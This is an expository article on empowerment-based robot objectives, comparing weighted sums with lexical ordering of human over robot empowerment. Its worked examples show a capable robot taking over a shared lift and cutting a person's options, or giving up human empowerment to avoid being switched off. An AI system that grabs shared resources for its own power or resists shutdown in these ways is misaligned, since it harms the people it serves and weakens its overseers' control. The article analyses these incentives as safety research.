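# Lexical and weighted priority between human and robot empowerment

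## What human and robot empowerment measure, and why a robot might be given both

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what that agent later senses. The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a drive for animals and robots that have no particular task. An agent that follows this drive keeps its options open. A robot can also compute the empowerment of someone else, such as a person it works beside, and act to keep that person's options open. Some designs have the robot raise both the person's empowerment and its own, giving priority to the person's.

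That lower priority matters because a robot's empowerment is close to what people ordinarily call power, and few people would want a machine that gathers power for its own sake. A robot that optimizes hard searches a very wide range of actions and takes whichever scores highest. Whether its own empowerment keeps the lower priority under that search depends on how the designer combines the two quantities and, less obviously, on how often the robot's options affect the person's empowerment at all.

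### Channel capacity, and the count of outcomes

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) point out in *Keep Your Options Open* that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as high rank does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. Othello players use a crude version of this idea when they count "mobility", the number of moves open to a player. Empowerment refines the count by including only outcomes that the agent can tell apart and by accounting for chance.

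The refinement comes from treating the world as a communication channel. The agent sends by acting and receives by sensing, some steps later, what its actions did. Claude Shannon's theory of communication assigns every channel a capacity, the largest amount of information, in bits, that a sender could reliably get through it. Write A for a sequence of n actions, S for the sensor reading that follows it, and r for the state of the world at the start. The agent's empowerment in r is then

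E(r) = max over p(a) of I(A; S | r)

where p(a) ranges over all the ways of distributing probability across action sequences. The quantity I is the mutual information between actions and reading. It equals H(S) − H(S | A), the uncertainty about the reading before one knows the actions minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows them.

In a deterministic world, empowerment depends only on the number of distinct outcomes the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*. Each action sequence has exactly one outcome, so knowing the actions removes all uncertainty about the reading. H(S | A) is therefore zero, and only H(S) remains. Entropy is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, and the agent can always make them so by picking one action sequence for each outcome and choosing among these with equal probability. With N distinct reachable outcomes,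 the maximum is log2 N bits, so eight outcomes give 3 bits and each doubling adds one more.

The standard illustration is a maze on a ten-by-ten grid, where the agent can step in four directions or stay put. Five steps allow 3,125 action sequences, but many end in the same cell, and empowerment depends only on how many different cells the agent can reach. Salge and colleagues report values between 3.46 and 5.52 bits, or 11 reachable cells from the most cramped position and 46 from the best.

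*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) explains why empowerment takes a maximum over distributions of actions. The simpler assumption, that the agent picks its actions at random, gives a misleading result when many actions do the same thing. Suppose a person has a hundred actions available, of which ninety-nine do nothing and one opens a door. If all hundred are equally likely, the mutual information is about 0.08 bits. The capacity is 1 bit, which is the sensible figure because the person can decide whether the door opens.

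Noise reduces empowerment, because outcomes count only to the extent that the agent can choose among them. If a person's only possible action is to press a button that opens one of eight doors at random, eight outcomes may occur, but H(S) and H(S | A) are both 3 bits, so the person's empowerment is zero. With eight reliable buttons, one for each door, the same person's empowerment would be 3 bits.

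### Horizon, sensors and the choice of an action

A designer must make two choices before computing empowerment. The first is the horizon, the number of future steps n. In the maze, one-step empowerment depends only on the walls next to the agent. Salge and colleagues remark that an agent locked in a room with walls just one step away therefore scores the same as an agent in an open field. An object such as a movable box affects empowerment only when the agent can reach it within n steps, at which point the value jumps.

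Empowerment also depends on what the agent senses. Klyubin and his colleagues put a pushable box in the middle of an open grid and computed five-step empowerment twice. Empowerment rose near the box when the agent could sense the box's position, but the box made no difference when the agent could not, even though it could still push the box as before. This matters when a robot computes a person's empowerment, because the designer supplies the model of what the person senses. If that model includes only the person's position, the robot will protect the person's freedom of movement but give no weight to whether the person can still phone a friend.

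Computing empowerment and acting on it are separate operations. The distribution over actions that achieves the maximum in the formula is used only to score a state. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, stress that it does not predict what the person will do. In a second stage, the agent computes the empowerment of the state that would follow each available action and takes the action with the highest result. Such an agent will walk to the edge of a cliff because it could jump from there, but it will not jump because it would have fewer options at the bottom. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, distinguish similarly between being in control and exerting control. Their hiker is in control while staying on a summit from which many trails lead down,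 and exerts control by taking one of them.

Scoring and acting are separate, so an agent can choose its actions by scoring another agent's empowerment instead of its own. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calls an agent *egoistic* if it takes the action that maximizes its own next-state empowerment, and *altruistic* if it takes the action that maximizes the empowerment of some other named agent. The objective of a robot with both aims contains a human term, E_H, which measures the person's empowerment, and a self-term, E_R, which measures the robot's own.

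Unlike in the single-agent case, what the person can bring about depends on what the robot will do, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define human empowerment relative to the robot's policy, its rule for choosing actions. An erratic robot adds noise to the person's channel and so lowers E_H even if it never blocks the person.

Empowerment does not take goals into account, and this limitation affects everything that follows. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that an assistant maximizing a person's empowerment can reject an interface that would let the person attain every goal they might have, in favor of one with wide influence over things irrelevant to all of those goals. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham accordingly measure human power by the goals a person could attain. A high E_H means that the person can make many perceptible differences, but they may not care about any of them.

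### Salge and Polani's counterpart to the Three Laws

The best-known proposal for giving a robot both human and robot empowerment comes from Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws, from a 1942 short story, forbid a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. They also require it to obey human orders unless these conflict with the First Law, and to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the first two. Salge and Polani accept the spirit of these rules but doubt that anyone can build a robot that follows their wording, since nobody has an unambiguous definition of "harm", even in court. They propose three information-theoretic quantities as substitutes. They claim only that these capture some of the intuitions behind the Laws, and do not present them as a complete account of ethical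 behaviour.

Human empowerment (E_H), the channel capacity from the person's actions to the person's sensors, takes the place of the First Law. In one simulation, a laser beam blocks the person's path but doesn't harm the robot, whose body can interrupt the beam. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in front of the laser, though the increase is large only when the person is close enough to want to get past. It is low when the robot stands right beside the person and gets in the way. A robot maximizing E_H would therefore block the beam and avoid obstructing the person, without any rule about lasers or doorways. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to software by training a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the design decisions to the programmer.

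Salge and Polani replace the Second Law, obedience, with human-to-robot transfer empowerment, the channel capacity from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. A robot that keeps this quantity high stays where the person can affect it and responds consistently, so the person can learn to direct it by gesture. They acknowledge that this is much less than following orders.

Robot empowerment, the capacity from the robot's actions to its own sensors, corresponds to the Third Law. Of the three measures, it at first seems the hardest to justify, since one could instead try to build a purely altruistic robot. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, Salge says that one wants a robot to stay operational and to do the same for its human partner. The paper gives fuller reasons.

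The most straightforward reason to include the robot's own empowerment is self-preservation. A robot that has broken down, run out of power or got stuck in a corner can bring about few outcomes or none, so its empowerment is at or near zero. The designer therefore doesn't need to add a separate penalty for each kind of breakdown. Salge and Polani cite a physical robot, built by Leu and colleagues in 2013, that followed a person around a room while trying to maintain its own empowerment. It kept clear of walls and avoided a narrow passage where it might have got stuck.

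Salge and Polani also value readiness, which is a reason to want more than the robot's survival. A robot with high empowerment can do many different things from where it is, so it can respond to a wider variety of challenges, including unforeseen ones. A robot can survive by sitting safely on its charger, but it is better prepared with charged batteries, a clear floor and a set of tools. Readiness has no natural limit, though, because some further capacity might always be useful.

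Salge and Polani's remaining reason is that any general guideline for robots should settle what to do when several actions produce essentially the same desired outcome. They ask for good secondary criteria to apply once the primary job is secure. They do not propose robot empowerment in particular for this task, but giving it lower priority than human empowerment will break such ties. When two actions serve the person equally well, the robot takes the one that leaves it with more options.

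In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani suggest that people build robots to increase their own options, and that a robot's self-preservation is a short-term proxy for the person's long-term empowerment. If this were always true, giving the robot its own empowerment term would raise little concern. But they offer it as a conjecture, and one of their own observations suggests that the robot's empowerment can conflict with the person's. In one simulation, the person is surrounded by a zone where their movements can trigger the robot's safety shutdown. The robot's empowerment begins to drop in the area where the person gains influence over the robot. Salge and Polani conclude that control over a shared variable is limited, so if one agent has all of it, the other has none.

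### Two senses of "subordinate"

Everyone in this discussion wants the robot empowerment term to be subordinate to the human empowerment term. "Subordinate" can refer to two requirements, and a design can meet either without the other.

The first requirement is that *the robot never accepts a loss of human empowerment in exchange for more of its own*. Suppose the robot's objective contains only E_H and E_R, and each option is scored by the state it leads to. The robot meets this requirement if it never takes an option when another available option has a higher E_H, however much E_R it would gain. Asimov's Third Law has this form. It lets the robot protect itself only when doing so doesn't conflict with a higher law, and it doesn't limit how much of the robot's behaviour can be self-protection.

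The second requirement is that *the self-term does not govern behaviour*. One can test this by deleting the self-term, or replacing it with something quite different, such as a preference for standing still, and seeing how much the robot's behaviour changes. The more the behaviour changes, the more the self-term was governing it. This requirement is therefore a matter of degree, whereas a single instance is enough to violate the first.

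Similarly, a committee chair who votes only to break ties can never overrule a majority, but decides every motion if the other members always split evenly. Conversely, a robot might follow the human term in 999 decisions out of a thousand and, in the remaining one, give up a large part of the person's empowerment for a larger gain in its own.

Human empowerment (E_H) and robot empowerment (E_R) are usually combined in one of two ways. A weighted sum trades bits of one for bits of the other at a fixed rate, while a lexical ordering uses E_R only to choose between options with equal E_H. As an example for comparing them, a robot shares a building with one person and has three options. The building is deterministic, and the horizon is the same throughout. The figures are assumed, and give the number of distinct outcomes the robot and the person could each bring about after the robot acts.

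| The robot's option | Person's outcomes | E_H | Robot's outcomes | E_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 | 3 bits | 4 | 2 bits |
| Collect keys and tools | 8 | 3 bits | 64 | 6 bits |
| Take over the shared lift | 4 | 2 bits | 256 | 8 bits |

Will the robot take the lift? If it leaves the lift alone, what determines whether it waits or goes to collect the keys?

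## How a weighted sum trades human empowerment for robot empowerment

A weighted sum multiplies each kind of empowerment by a number the designer chooses, then adds the results. Whether the robot takes the lift depends on those numbers. *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) gives a worked example from a video game. Its companion is a non-player character (NPC), meaning one the software controls, and it helps a human player without any programmed knowledge of the player's goals. Here the companion corresponds to the robot and the player to the person.

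The method, coupled empowerment maximisation, has an agent choose its actions based on both its own empowerment and another agent's. *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, by Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues, introduced it in a proposal for software that makes art alongside people. In that proposal, an agent may maximize its partner's empowerment to support them or minimize it for a while to challenge them, whereas the game companion only maximizes it.

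### The exchange rate

The companion scores each action open to it as

score = α_P · E[E_H] + α_T · E[E_T] + α_C · E[E_R]

and takes the action with the highest score. E_H is the player's empowerment and E_R the companion's own. E_T is transfer empowerment from the companion's actions to the player's sensors, so it measures how much the companion can affect what the player perceives. The outer E[·] marks an expected value, an average over what the player might do next. The weights are 0.5 for the player, 0.3 for transfer and 0.2 for the companion. Guckelsberger and his colleagues arrived at these numbers by experiment, and their order matches three duties that the designers had set for a good companion: keep the player alive, support the player, and survive in order to go on doing so.

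Leave transfer aside for now. Only the ratio of the two remaining weights affects which action wins, because multiplying both by the same number rescales every score equally. Dividing through by 0.5 gives

score = E_H + λ · E_R, with λ = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4

so one human bit trades for 1/λ = 2.5 robot bits. In terms of outcomes, the robot will halve the person's options whenever doing so multiplies its own by more than 2^2.5, or about 5.7.

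This rate applies to the proportion of options a person loses, regardless of how many they started with. A person who goes from 1,000 outcomes to 500 loses one bit, as does a person who goes from two to one and has no choice left. A robot gain of 2.5 bits offsets either loss. To offset the loss of all a person's empowerment, the robot must gain E_H/λ bits. That is 7.5 bits for a person with eight outcomes but only 2.5 for a person with two, so a weighted sum gives the least protection to the person with the fewest options.

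Robot empowerment can also be easy to increase. Suppose a robot could gain control of three lamps and switch each on or off, whatever else it does. If it senses the lamps, its possible outcomes multiply by eight and E_R rises by 3 bits, which count as much as 1.2 human bits at λ = 0.4. To get the lamps, a robot with the companion's weights would halve a person's options.

Because the policy uses expected values, it also accepts risks to human empowerment in exchange for robot empowerment. A one-in-ten chance that a person with 3 bits loses all of them is an expected loss of 0.3 human bits. A certain gain of more than 0.75 robot bits outweighs that loss, and the robot gains that much when it can reach about 70 percent more outcomes.

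### What the transfer term adds

In the companion's policy, transfer empowerment runs from the companion to the player, so it rewards the companion for having influence over the player and does not belong on the player's side of the balance. Salge and Polani later chose the opposite direction, from the person to the robot, for their substitute for the Second Law, partly to avoid giving the robot an incentive to take control away from the person.

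The two terms that reward the companion's influence have weights of 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.5, the same as the weight on the player's empowerment. An action that raises both terms by one bit therefore offsets the loss of one bit of the player's empowerment. The exchange rate for such an action is one to one, rather than the 2.5 to one calculated from the 0.2 weight alone.

How often human and robot empowerment rise together depends on the sensors. Salge and Polani observe that if the human and the robot both sensed the whole environment, human empowerment and human-to-robot transfer empowerment would be the same quantity. Likewise, if player and companion sensed the same things, the companion's influence on the player's sensors would equal its influence on its own, and the policy would reduce to E_H + E_R, with λ = 1. The game avoids this by giving each character a sensor for its own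 position, orientation and health. The same weights would give a different exchange rate between human and robot empowerment if the robot and the person were both watching the same room.

### The running example, and a more capable robot

The robot in the shared building has no transfer term, so λ alone sets how it trades human empowerment for robot empowerment. The table gives its scores at λ = 0.4, along with those of a more capable robot that differs only in being able to bring about 4,096 outcomes (12 bits) with the lift instead of 256 (8 bits).

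| Option | E_H | E_R | Score | E_R, more capable robot | Score, more capable robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 2 | 3.8 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Collect keys and tools | 3 | 6 | **5.4** | 6 | 5.4 |
| Take over the shared lift | 2 | 8 | 5.2 | 12 | **6.8** |

The original robot collects the tools, because taking the lift instead would reduce the person's empowerment by one bit and give the robot only 2 bits more than the tools would, which count as 0.8 after weighting. The more capable robot takes the lift, because it gains 6 bits more than it would from the tools, which count as 2.4. The weight and the person's loss from the lift are the same in both cases.

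In general, the robot accepts a loss of d human bits to gain g robot bits whenever λ > d/g. This threshold is 1/2 for the original robot and 1/6 for the more capable one, which stays out of the lift only if λ is below 1/6. A designer who tested λ = 0.4 on the original robot would have seen it stay out of the lift, and might reasonably have concluded that the self-term was subordinate.

Whether a weight λ keeps the robot's empowerment subordinate therefore depends on how much E_R can vary. If R is the largest difference in E_R between any two options, and λR is less than d, the robot never gives up d bits of human empowerment for its own, however hard it searches. If λR is greater than d, the designer depends on the robot never meeting, or never finding, an option where such a trade raises the weighted sum. A wider search makes the robot more likely to find one. Making λ small enough to rule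 out any loss of human empowerment would imitate a lexical ordering.

### How far the self-term can grow

Empowerment has a ceiling, so R does too. A sensor reading can't carry more information about the robot's actions than the actions themselves contain. With k possible actions at each of n steps there are k^n action sequences, and choosing among them involves at most

log2(k^n) = n · log2 k bits.

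A robot's empowerment is at most the horizon times the logarithm of the number of actions available at each step. Over two steps, a robot needs at least 16 actions per step to reach 8 bits and at least 64 to reach 12. The number of readings that its sensors can distinguish sets another limit, which may be lower.

Although this growth is logarithmic, a robot's possible actions multiply when it acquires equipment. A robot that operates one arm with 16 settings has 4 bits of empowerment per step. With ten such arms that move independently, it has 16^10 combinations of settings, or 40 bits per step. The bits from separately controlled devices add up, as they did with the three lamps, and a robot connected to a building or a computer network might come to control a great many devices.

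The human term also has a ceiling, set by the actions in the designer's model of the person. A capable robot can raise E_H by unlocking doors or handing over tools, but only up to that ceiling. If the person's modelled actions stay the same while the robot keeps acquiring devices, the range of the robot's own term grows without a matching increase in the range of the human term, and a fixed λ protects the person less and less.

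Some upgrades affect the robot's choices only when one option would switch it off. Suppose finer motor control multiplies the number of outcomes the robot can reach by 16 in every state where it is working. E_R then rises by 4 bits in each of those states, which makes no difference when the robot compares them with each other. But a robot that is off has zero bits either way, so the upgrade gives it more reason to avoid being switched off. At λ = 0.4, a robot with 6 bits would sacrifice up to 2.4 bits of human empowerment to stay on. After the upgrade it has 10 bits and would sacrifice up to 4, which is more than the 3 bits the person in the building has.

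### What the companion did in the dungeon

Guckelsberger and his colleagues tested their companion in a small dungeon of rooms and corridors. Player, companion and enemies take turns, and each has six possible actions: move one step in any of four directions, shoot or stand idle. The enemies always chase or shoot at the nearest character who is not an enemy. The companion looks two steps ahead, so any character's empowerment can be at most 2 · log2 6, or about 5.2 bits. The tests were qualitative. The researchers set up situations, described what the companion did and reported how far they could vary the weights before that behaviour stopped.

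In the simplest situation, an enemy is about to shoot the player, and the companion can shoot the enemy. A dead player has zero empowerment, so E_H is highest where the companion can kill the enemy or step into the line of fire. The companion killed the enemy at any values of α_C and α_T, as long as α_P was above zero. Those two weights probably made no difference because the companion had little to lose by shooting, so the terms hardly competed.

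This rescue worked at first only when the companion looked further ahead than the player's remaining health points. A character in the game acts as well with one health point as with ten, so wounds did not lower E_H until death was near. The designers changed the companion's model so that a wounded character's actions fail more often, in proportion to the health lost. Each wound then lowers E_H a little, and the companion acts to prevent wounds as well as death. But a badly wounded player now has less empowerment, so saving that player's life adds less to the weighted sum.

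In another test, the player leaves a room through a narrow corridor. The companion can't step sideways in the corridor, so its own empowerment, E_R, is low there, and a companion that maximized only E_R would stay in the middle of the room. The transfer term has to outweigh this effect for the companion to follow. With the other weights at their defaults, the companion followed the player when the transfer term's weight, α_T, was at least 0.3. The default is exactly 0.3, so the published weights are at the lower limit of the range that works.

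In open space, E_H drops when the companion stands directly beside, in front of or behind the player, because it blocks a step. Transfer empowerment still draws the companion close, so the two together put it on the player's diagonals, where it is near but not in the way. Guckelsberger and his colleagues give no limits on the weights for this case. They found that the companion tended to flee from the player's line of fire. Its model assumed that a shot from the player was no less likely than any other move, so standing there lowered its expected empowerment. They kept the weights unchanged and had the companion ignore any player action that was likely to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero. They call this trust, and they consider coordination of this kind strictly necessary for supportive behaviour.

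In the last situation, one enemy threatens the companion and another threatens the player, so the terms conflict directly. When the player is healthy enough to survive a hit, the companion saves itself first and lets the player take the damage. It then kills the player's attacker before it can kill the player, and finally deals with its own attacker. When the player has only one health point left, the companion sacrifices itself to save the player. Guckelsberger and his colleagues report this sacrifice for the default weights and for values of α_P above 0.5.

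A simplified calculation shows how much this sacrifice depends on the companion's limited abilities. Suppose the companion must choose between its own death, which reduces E_R and E_T to zero, and the player's, which reduces E_H to zero but leaves the companion as it was. It saves the player if

0.5 · E_H > 0.2 · E_R + 0.3 · E_T.

If all three quantities are equal, so are the two sides, and the default weights leave the companion indifferent. Even if E_T is negligible, the companion lets the player die once its own empowerment is more than 2.5 times the player's. If the player has 4 bits, the companion would need more than 10, about twice the maximum in the dungeon. The player and companion have the same six actions there, and nobody tested the weights on a companion that could do far more than the player it was protecting.

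### Is it acceptable for the companion to save itself first?

The companion that lets the player get shot gives up some human empowerment to keep its own, which it would never do if its empowerment were strictly subordinate to the player's. Salge and Polani concede that this behaviour violates the hierarchy of the Three Laws, but argue that it may be in the player's rational interest, since keeping the companion could be worth losing one health point. They note that this assumes the companion correctly predicts that a single hit will do no serious harm.

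In their thought experiment, a robot must either scratch one person or allow every robot on earth to be destroyed. A strict reading of the Laws requires it to avoid the scratch, although almost anyone would accept a scratch to keep all the world's robots. Without those robots, people would have fewer machines to protect and help them, and would have to rebuild.

Both cases are persuasive because the robot's survival helps people later. The weighted sum credits robot empowerment whether or not it helps anyone. In the dungeon, the surviving companion went on to save the player, but its policy would still credit 0.2 for every bit of E_R if the player were about to leave the dungeon for good. The defence justifies some of the weighted sum's trades by their effect on the person, which the self-term does not measure.

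In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) made the weight on the player's empowerment negative to produce an enemy. One enemy could shoot from a distance and had weights of 0.5 on its own empowerment and −0.5 on the player's. It stayed in its half of an arena, away from the narrow gaps leading to the player's half, and killed the player only if the player came to it. The researchers called it an "opportunist". When they lowered the weight on its own empowerment to 0.1 and set the player's to −1, it became a "daredevil" that chased and shot at the player. The weight on its own empowerment had kept the opportunist in its half, much as it had kept the companion out of the corridor.

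### Larger tests

The dungeon scenarios were few, and the designers of the method chose them. A master's thesis at Aalto University advised by Guckelsberger, *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, tested the method in 39,240 runs. Monte Carlo tree search, a standard search algorithm, stood in for the human player on 120 maps under varying rules. Its partner was a character driven by coupled empowerment maximisation in one of three parametrisations, and a character that acted at random served as the baseline.

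The parametrisation meant to be antagonistic lowered the player's score relative to the random character, but no parametrisation produced supportive behaviour that was visible in the scores. The weights clearly had some effect, because both characters chose their actions with different frequencies under different parametrisations.

This weakens the case for the method based on the dungeon scenarios, but it has several possible explanations. Empowerment doesn't take goals into account, so a companion could give the player more options without adding any that lead to points. Hindering may also be easier than helping, since blocking one route to a goal can lower the player's score, while opening three useless ones doesn't raise it. Or the self-term may have drawn the companion away from what the player was doing. The scores alone are not enough to tell which of these explanations apply, and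 they need different remedies. Lowering λ would help only with the last.

A further test concerns adding a second agent's empowerment to a sum. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that shares a small grid with two simulated people, a user it is meant to help and a bystander, and moves boxes that block their way. They measured what they call effective empowerment, which is how much information a person's actions actually carry about later states, rather than the most they could carry under any way of choosing them. When they trained the assistant to maximize only the user's empowerment, it often left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant did. In one layout it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.

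As a remedy, Yang and her colleagues tried a joint objective, the unweighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They credit it to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, Salge and colleagues, 2020). They generated 110 layouts, and the user-only assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the user reached significantly fewer goals with the joint objective, and the bystander reached significantly more.

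Both terms in this sum belong to people whom the assistant affects. The sum has no term for the assistant's own empowerment, so the test doesn't directly show what happens when a robot values its own empowerment. It does show that adding a second term can leave the person whose term was previously the only one worse off. This happened with equal weights, which correspond to λ = 1. A term for the robot's own empowerment would compete with the human term in the same way, but the robot might be the only one to gain.

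Yang and her colleagues also found that more capable assistants don't always do more harm. They gave user-only assistants four levels of ability and tested each level on 100 layouts. Assistants that could only push boxes disempowered the bystander in 43 percent of layouts, and those that could also pull them did so in 56 percent. The figure fell to 31 percent for assistants that could move any box from anywhere, and to 27 percent for those that could also freeze the bystander in place. The researchers suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, so it harms the bystander less often.

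The same could happen in the shared building. If the more capable robot could put up its own hoist, gaining 12 bits while leaving the person's 3 bits intact, that option would score 7.8 and beat the lift's 6.8. Greater capability widens the range of the self-term and so raises the largest loss to the person that the robot would accept, but it may also give the robot ways to gain without causing any loss. A weight cannot ensure that such an alternative exists, and there may be none when control over something is limited, as with a lift that only one party can use at a time.

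### Can any weight be more than arbitrary?

Salge and Polani object to weighted sums on more general grounds. They say that adding the terms with some set of weights is easy, but always raises the question of whether the chosen trade-off is arbitrary. They think a bit of human empowerment should be worth more than a bit of human-to-robot transfer empowerment, but they don't specify how much more. Yang and her colleagues had the same difficulty with the two people in their setup and found no ground truth about whom to prioritize.

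A weight that works in one setting can't be expected to work in others, so it isn't enough to reply that engineers choose arbitrary numbers all the time and that a weight needs only to work. Guckelsberger and his colleagues warn that their configuration might not work in an arbitrary game, and the running example shows why changing the robot is enough to make a weight stop working.

Normalizing the terms can limit how much human empowerment the robot trades for its own. A bit of robot empowerment and a bit of human empowerment come from different sets of actions and different sensors, so the designer could divide each term by its own maximum and add the resulting fractions. Suppose the person's maximum is 3 bits and the more capable robot's is 12. With λ = 0.4 applied to the fractions, collecting the tools scores 3/3 + 0.4 · 6/12 = 1.2, and taking the lift scores 2/3 + 0.4 · 12/12, or about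 1.07, so the robot leaves the lift alone. However capable the robot becomes, its self-term contributes at most 0.4, which corresponds to 1.2 of the person's 3 bits.

Normalizing deals with the growth of the self-term's range, but the trade-off is still just as arbitrary because the designer has to pick the divisor as well as λ. The theoretical ceiling can be far above anything the robot could attain. In the ten-by-ten maze, five steps with five actions give a ceiling of 11.6 bits, but the best cell offers only 5.52. Dividing by the highest value yet observed is more realistic, but then the exchange rate changes whenever the robot finds a higher one. Dividing the human term by the person's ceiling has the unwelcome result that if the person becomes capable of more and the ceiling rises from 3 bits to 6, each bit they lose counts half as much.

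The designer could instead rescale each term to run from 0 for the worst option currently available to 1 for the best, but the robot's choice would then depend on options it does not take. With a weight of 0.6, the more capable robot scores the tools at 1.24 and the lift at 0.6, so it collects the tools. If it could also lock the person in, leaving the person with 0 bits and itself with 2, the human term would have to cover the range from 0 bits to 3. Losing one bit would then count for less, and the lift's score would rise to about 1.27 while the tools stayed at 1.24. The robot would switch to the lift, even though it doesn't choose the new option.

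Salge and Polani look for a natural trade-off in the human term itself. They conjecture that a robot's self-preservation is a proxy for the person's long-term empowerment. If so, a human term with a long enough horizon would make a separate self-term unnecessary. In the case of the scratch, it would weigh one small injury now against the many injuries that the surviving robots could prevent. A bit of robot empowerment would then be worth whatever it eventually added to the person's empowerment. Keys and tools that might open a door for the person next week would have some value, while control of the lift, which only takes options away from the person, would have none. A fixed λ instead gives each bit of robot empowerment the same weight in both cases.

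If the conjecture is right, the self-term substitutes for foresight, and its correct weight varies by situation. Computing far ahead is difficult because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, from 3,125 at five steps in the maze to almost ten million at ten, and the robot's predictions of what people will do become less reliable.

Guckelsberger and his colleagues suggest two more practical ways to avoid setting the weights by hand in their game. The first is to evolve them through automated play, with a general game-playing program standing in for the human. This would fit the weights to a particular game and to the designer's chosen measure of success, but a companion with new abilities would need new weights. The second is to turn the hierarchy of duties directly into the rule for choosing actions, so that the companion maximizes the player's empowerment first,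 then transfer empowerment, and its own empowerment last. Under this rule, no gain in a lower-ranked kind of empowerment could make up for a loss in a higher-ranked one.

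## Lexical ordering of human over robot empowerment

A lexical ordering works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. Applied to empowerment, it ranks option a above option b if

E_H(a) > E_H(b), or E_H(a) = E_H(b) and E_R(a) > E_R(b).

In the shared building, the person keeps 3 bits of empowerment if the robot waits or collects the tools, but only 2 if it takes the lift. The robot therefore never takes the lift, whether doing so would give it 8 bits or 1,000. It chooses between the other two options by comparing its own empowerment, and collects the tools because that gives it 6 bits, while waiting gives it 2. It would still collect them if they added only a thousandth of a bit.

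Lexical ordering rules out any trade of human empowerment for robot empowerment, but the self-term can still govern the robot's behaviour. If the designer replaced the self-term with a preference for standing still, the robot would wait instead of collecting the tools.

### From single choices to whole policies

A designer can apply the ordering to each of a robot's choices separately or to its policy as a whole. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond et al., 2022) defines the version for policies by elimination. The procedure starts with every possible policy and adds up the highest-priority quantity over time for each one, usually giving later steps less weight. It discards every policy that falls short of the highest total, then repeats the process with the next quantity among the remaining policies. If E_H comes first and E_R second, the policies left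 at the end have the highest possible total E_H and, among the policies that reach it, the highest total E_R.

The two versions can produce different behaviour. Suppose the person will later want to leave through a heavy door that only the robot can hold open, and the horizon is too short for the door to affect E_H now. If the robot applies the ordering choice by choice, waiting and collecting the tools tie on E_H, so it collects the tools to increase its own empowerment. When the person gets to the door, the robot is at the other end of the building. The person now has fewer options than if the robot had waited, although no single choice traded human empowerment for robot empowerment. If the robot applies the ordering to whole policies, it takes the later loss into account from the start and waits.

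A robot that applies the ordering to whole policies may also lower E_H briefly, for instance by crossing the person's path to unlock a room. It does so only when the person gains more over the whole run, never to raise E_R.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, prove that if such a problem has finitely many states and actions, and later steps count for less, some policy is both deterministic and lexically best from every starting state. Neither property is guaranteed when a designer instead sets a minimum for one quantity and maximizes the other. For example, if the robot had to leave the person at least 2.5 bits on average and otherwise maximized E_R, its best policy would be to toss a coin between the tools and the lift, which gives the person exactly 2.5 bits on average and the robot 7. The lexical ordering would not let the robot give up any human empowerment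 to increase its own.

### Why no single number can express the ordering

Most methods for choosing actions maximize a single number. But if E_H can take any value within a range, as it can in a noisy world, no weighted sum or other formula can turn each pair (E_H, E_R) into a single number that preserves the lexical ordering. The standard argument for this is associated with the economist Gérard Debreu.

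Suppose there were such a formula, u. For each value h of human empowerment, u(h, 6) would have to be greater than u(h, 2), because the robot prefers 6 bits to 2 when the person's empowerment is the same. These two numbers are the ends of an interval. The interval for any higher value of human empowerment must lie entirely above the interval for h, because the person's empowerment comes first, so no two intervals overlap. Each interval contains at least one fraction, so every possible value of E_H would have a fraction of its own. But a sequence can list all the fractions, and Georg Cantor proved that no sequence can list all the real numbers in a range, so there are too few fractions and the formula cannot exist.

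This fact has a counterpart in the theory of rational choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent's preferences among lotteries can be represented as maximizing the expected value of one number exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if it ranks p above q and q above r, it also ranks p above r. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers. Continuity means that if the agent ranks p above q and q above r, some mixture of p and r is as good to it as q.

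A lexical ordering violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms. The robot in the building prefers the tools to waiting, and waiting to the lift. Suppose a lottery gives it the tools with probability α and the lift otherwise. If α is even slightly below 1, the person's expected empowerment is below 3 bits, so the lottery is worse than waiting. If α is exactly 1, the lottery is better than waiting, so there is no value of α at which the two are equally good.

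Shakerinava and colleagues build on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence always correspond to maximizing an expected list of numbers, compared lexically. Continuity reduces the list to one entry. Giving up continuity is therefore a limited departure from standard theory, and the robot can still plan by computing expected values, as long as it keeps two of them.

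### How small a weight must be to imitate the ordering

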